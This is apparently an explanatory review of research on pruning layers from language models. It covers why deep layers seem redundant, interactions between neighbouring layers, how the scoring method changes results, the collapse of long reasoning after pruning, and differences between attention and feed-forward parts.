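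Deep layers come close to copying their input only if their updates grow more slowly than the residual stream. Suppose instead that each layer adds an update at right angles to the stream and raises the stream's squared length by 10%. The stream then keeps growing, but every update is about 32% as long as the stream it joins, at layer 50 as well as at layer 5.

Men and colleagues found some support for a link between pre-norm and redundancy. They trained pre-norm and post-norm models, and each layer's input and output were more similar under pre-norm. But the post-norm model's training broke down after about 26 billion tokens, which shows why developers might accept the drawbacks of pre-norm.

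They also pruned two models that use pre-norm but aren't transformers. With about a quarter of the layers removed, Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73%. Mamba's figure overstates how well it tolerates pruning. The intact model scored only 26.3% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so pruning couldn't lower that score much.

On this account, deep layers contribute little because of how developers build and train models, so other designs might make better use of them. Wang and colleagues list several attempts at this, including smaller initial weights, rescaled layer outputs and different forms of normalisation. The account doesn't show that existing models can do without their deep layers, since even a layer that makes a small update can decide a prediction.

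### Can nearby layers cover for each other?

Removing two nearby layers together usually does more damage than the total from removing each one alone. Layers that can replace each other would produce this pattern. If layers A and B can each supply the same information, removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both loses the information.

The positive interactions that Su and colleagues measured suggest that nearby layers partly duplicate each other's work. If the layers instead carried out successive steps of one calculation, the interactions would be negative, because removing either layer would ruin the calculation and removing the other as well would do no further damage.

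Compounding error could also explain why a model works without either of two layers but fails without both. Removing a layer gives later layers vectors unlike those they received in training. The later layers might still work after one removal but fail when a second pushes the vectors further from the usual range, even if the two removed layers had completely different functions.

Su and colleagues tested this by replacing each removed group with its mean update. If a group adds 3 to some entry for one token and 5 for another, its replacement adds 4 for both. This keeps the stream near its usual average but loses whatever the group computed for each particular token. The interaction between neighbours was no smaller with the mean updates (apparently 0.55, against 0.38 without them), so they attribute the interaction to the lost computation.

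This control doesn't rule out every kind of compounding error, because it corrects only the average disturbance. Each token still receives the wrong update, and two such errors could do more harm together than separately.

The loss function doesn't explain the interaction either. The change in the model's logits from removing the layers together differed by 50% to 70% from the sum of the changes from removing them separately, so the interaction arises inside the network.

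Duplication is the only explanation for which Su and colleagues found some support. They measured how similar two groups' updates were with linear CKA, which compares two sets of vectors while ignoring rotations. After they controlled for distance, the rank correlation between this similarity and the interaction was modest even in the two models where the link was clear (0.37 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B). Similar updates are also imperfect evidence that two groups do similar work.

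Later layers don't seem to compensate for a removed layer, since the amount they restored hardly predicted the interaction. It is more likely that any duplication already exists in the intact model, with several neighbouring layers each contributing part of the same information.

### The same questions, scored in two ways

Whether a layer looks necessary can depend on how the model gives its answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* tests this by removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scoring MMLU in three ways. Two compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and the third lets the model write freely until it reaches an answer.

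Only removing the earliest layers did much damage when the score came from probabilities, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write their answers. The questions were the same, so a difference in the knowledge tested can't explain the disagreement. Some layers that appear redundant when the score comes from probabilities are therefore necessary for writing answers.

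The paper attributes the drops to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long passages. Some of them could also occur because the pruned model no longer follows the answer format. Suppose it gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and gives most of the remaining probability to words that start a sentence. If A is right, a test that compares only the four letters' probabilities marks the model correct, but the same model may ramble and never name a letter when it writes freely.

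Pruned models can lose the answer format. After Su and colleagues removed a block of 10 layers from Qwen3-14B and repaired the gap, the model put only 6% of its probability on the four answer letters. Reporting how many written answers contain a valid option would help distinguish this problem from a loss of reasoning ability.

The same problem affects claims about individual layers. Removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B, such as layer 6, 23 or 35, severely reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Attention parts consist of parallel units called heads, and removing just one of certain heads in layer 35 cut accuracy by about 60 points. The paper calls these reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the model's last, so they may help to turn a finished answer into the right tokens, and the mathematics may happen in earlier layers.

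### Why long reasoning can collapse

Pruning hurts a model much more on long calculations than on short answers. Wang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B by block influence and found that accuracy declined gradually on MMLU but collapsed on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens. They write in the introduction that the collapse comes after removing one layer, but their detailed results show a large loss with one layer removed and a collapse only with two.

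They studied whether pruned models still benefit from test-time scaling, the gain in accuracy that comes from letting a model reason for longer. The table shows AIME24 accuracy for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three selection methods: block influence, reverse order and the merging method LaCo.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35% | 8% |
| 2,048 | 36% | 11% |
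| 8,192 | 45% | 15% |

The model without one layer still gained from longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it came close to the intact model and sometimes slightly exceeded it. With two layers missing, sixteen times as many tokens raised AIME24 accuracy by only 7 points, or about two problems. The other reasoning model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Wang and colleagues found that removing almost any single layer weakened its gain from longer reasoning.

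Some pruned models got stuck repeating themselves, which could use up their token limit before they answered. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 tokens at least 10 times. For Qwen3-8B pruned by block influence, the share of looping outputs rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed and to 100% with two. Changing the sampling settings didn't help. Penalizing repeated tokens and sampling very randomly both lowered accuracy.

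Wang and colleagues then trained all the weights of the pruned models on 10,000 worked mathematics solutions. The models with two or three layers missing improved considerably but remained far below the original, and the gap widened when the models had more tokens to reason with. In s1.1-7B, fine-tuning stopped the model from repeating the same text in loops and restored most of the checking and backtracking that pruning had suppressed. The models still often reached the wrong answer, so fine-tuning had restored the appearance of careful reasoning more fully than the ability to do it. The researchers acknowledge that retraining on a much larger scale might restore the lost gains.

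The choice of layers makes a large difference even here. They also fine-tuned pruned versions of Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 1,000 solutions, using five learning rates. These are the best AIME24 results:

| Selection method | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse order | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Block influence | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| LaCo | 26.7% | 16.7% |

Removing layers 34 and 33 (reverse order) worked better than removing layers 20 and 17 (block influence) at every learning rate. LaCo also picked layers near the end and did worst, so depth alone doesn't explain the differences. The figures are optimistic because Wang and colleagues picked the learning rate on the test problems. They are also noisy. With two layers removed in reverse order, accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 56.7% across the five rates. Even so, at the best rate the model solved 17 of 30 competition problems without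 those two layers, so it kept some of its capacity for long reasoning.

One explanation for the collapse is that some of the removed layers are needed only for reasoning. Another is that removal makes every step slightly less reliable. Suppose a solution has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the model solves 61% of problems. At 99.5%, it solves 8%. On one-step questions, the same change would lower accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

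The calculation is too pessimistic for models that can notice and correct their mistakes, although pruned models did this less often. Men and colleagues found that pruning hurt written summaries much more than multiple-choice answers, and they also suspected that accumulated errors were the cause. The larger Llama-2-13B kept 17.6 of its 23.5 points on XSum summaries, while Llama-2-7B fell almost to zero.

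Gromov and colleagues argued against accumulated errors as the explanation because letting the model write out its reasoning didn't make its MMLU accuracy more sensitive to pruning. But MMLU questions usually need far less reasoning than competition problems, so errors have less chance to build up. A better test would use problems of the same kind that differ only in the number of steps. Accuracy should fall smoothly as solutions get longer if each step has become slightly less reliable, whereas losing a specific skill should hurt even short problems that need it.

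### Llama, Qwen and hybrid models

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* reports that the similarity between layers' inputs fades quickly as layers get farther apart in Llama, OLMo and Mistral, but extends across much of the depth of Qwen models. The models with the most similar layers might be expected to be the easiest to prune. The table shows the effect of removing 7 layers, with perplexity averaged over three text collections.

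| Model | Average cosine between layers' inputs | Intact | Block influence | Locality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 8.5 | 67.2 | 42.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 13.7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |

When layers are chosen by block influence, Qwen3-8B looks like the least redundant of the three models, since its perplexity rises to 19 times the original. When the removed layers are spread across the model, Qwen's perplexity only doubles, while Llama's still rises fivefold. Changing the selection method can therefore reverse a judgement about how redundant a model is. The low 20% threshold that Gromov and colleagues found for earlier Qwen models may partly reflect their choice to remove one run of consecutive layers.

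Training can also change which layers matter. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture. The distilled version scored higher on GSM8K and was slightly less sensitive to losing deep layers, but both versions could lose 60 points or more without an early or middle layer. On a task of looking up a value by its key, Llama-3.1-8B needed only its first few layers, while the older LLaMA-7B also lost accuracy without some of its middle layers.

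In hybrid models, even neighbouring layers can be of different types. Taghibakhshi and colleagues found a saw-tooth pattern in the middle of Nemotron-H 8B, where removing a feed-forward layer changed the output more than removing the Mamba layer beside it. Near the start and end of the model, the Mamba layers mattered more. The first attention layer was among the least important layers in the model, even though only about 8% of the layers are attention layers, which leaves few others to compensate for its removal.

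Results from the hybrid also cast doubt on a general claim by Men and colleagues. Deleting layers did less harm in their experiments than narrowing them, and they inferred that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width. But when Taghibakhshi and colleagues searched for a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H, their leading candidates kept all 52 layers and were narrower instead. The two studies used different models, pruning methods and selection procedures, so neither establishes whether language models in general have more redundancy in depth or in width.

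### Attention and feed-forward parts

Removing whole layers can hide large differences between their two parts. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, cite earlier experiments in which researchers removed only one kind of part. Siddiqui and colleagues could remove 12 attention parts from Mistral and keep MMLU accuracy above 60%, but removing 4 feed-forward parts brought it below 30%. He and colleagues removed 8 parts of one kind at a time and measured average accuracy over several tasks:

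| Model | Intact | 8 attention parts removed | 8 feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 70.3% | 69.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

The comparison favours attention because its parts are smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention part has about 42 million weights and a feed-forward part about 176 million. Removing 8 feed-forward parts therefore saves about four times as much weight memory as removing 8 attention parts, although removing attention also reduces the data the model stores about earlier tokens.

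Stable accuracy doesn't show that the removed attention parts were inactive. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 of them from five models and checked two properties other than accuracy on eight datasets. These were calibration and whether the words that standard explanation methods pick out as important affect the prediction. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 60% right, the calibration error for that group is 20 points.

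Both properties often got worse, and they could change considerably while accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy also sometimes changed unexpectedly. Removing one attention part from Llama-2-7B raised accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0% on a set of film reviews but left it almost unchanged on yes/no questions about a passage. The gain on film reviews shows that the part was clearly active before it was removed.
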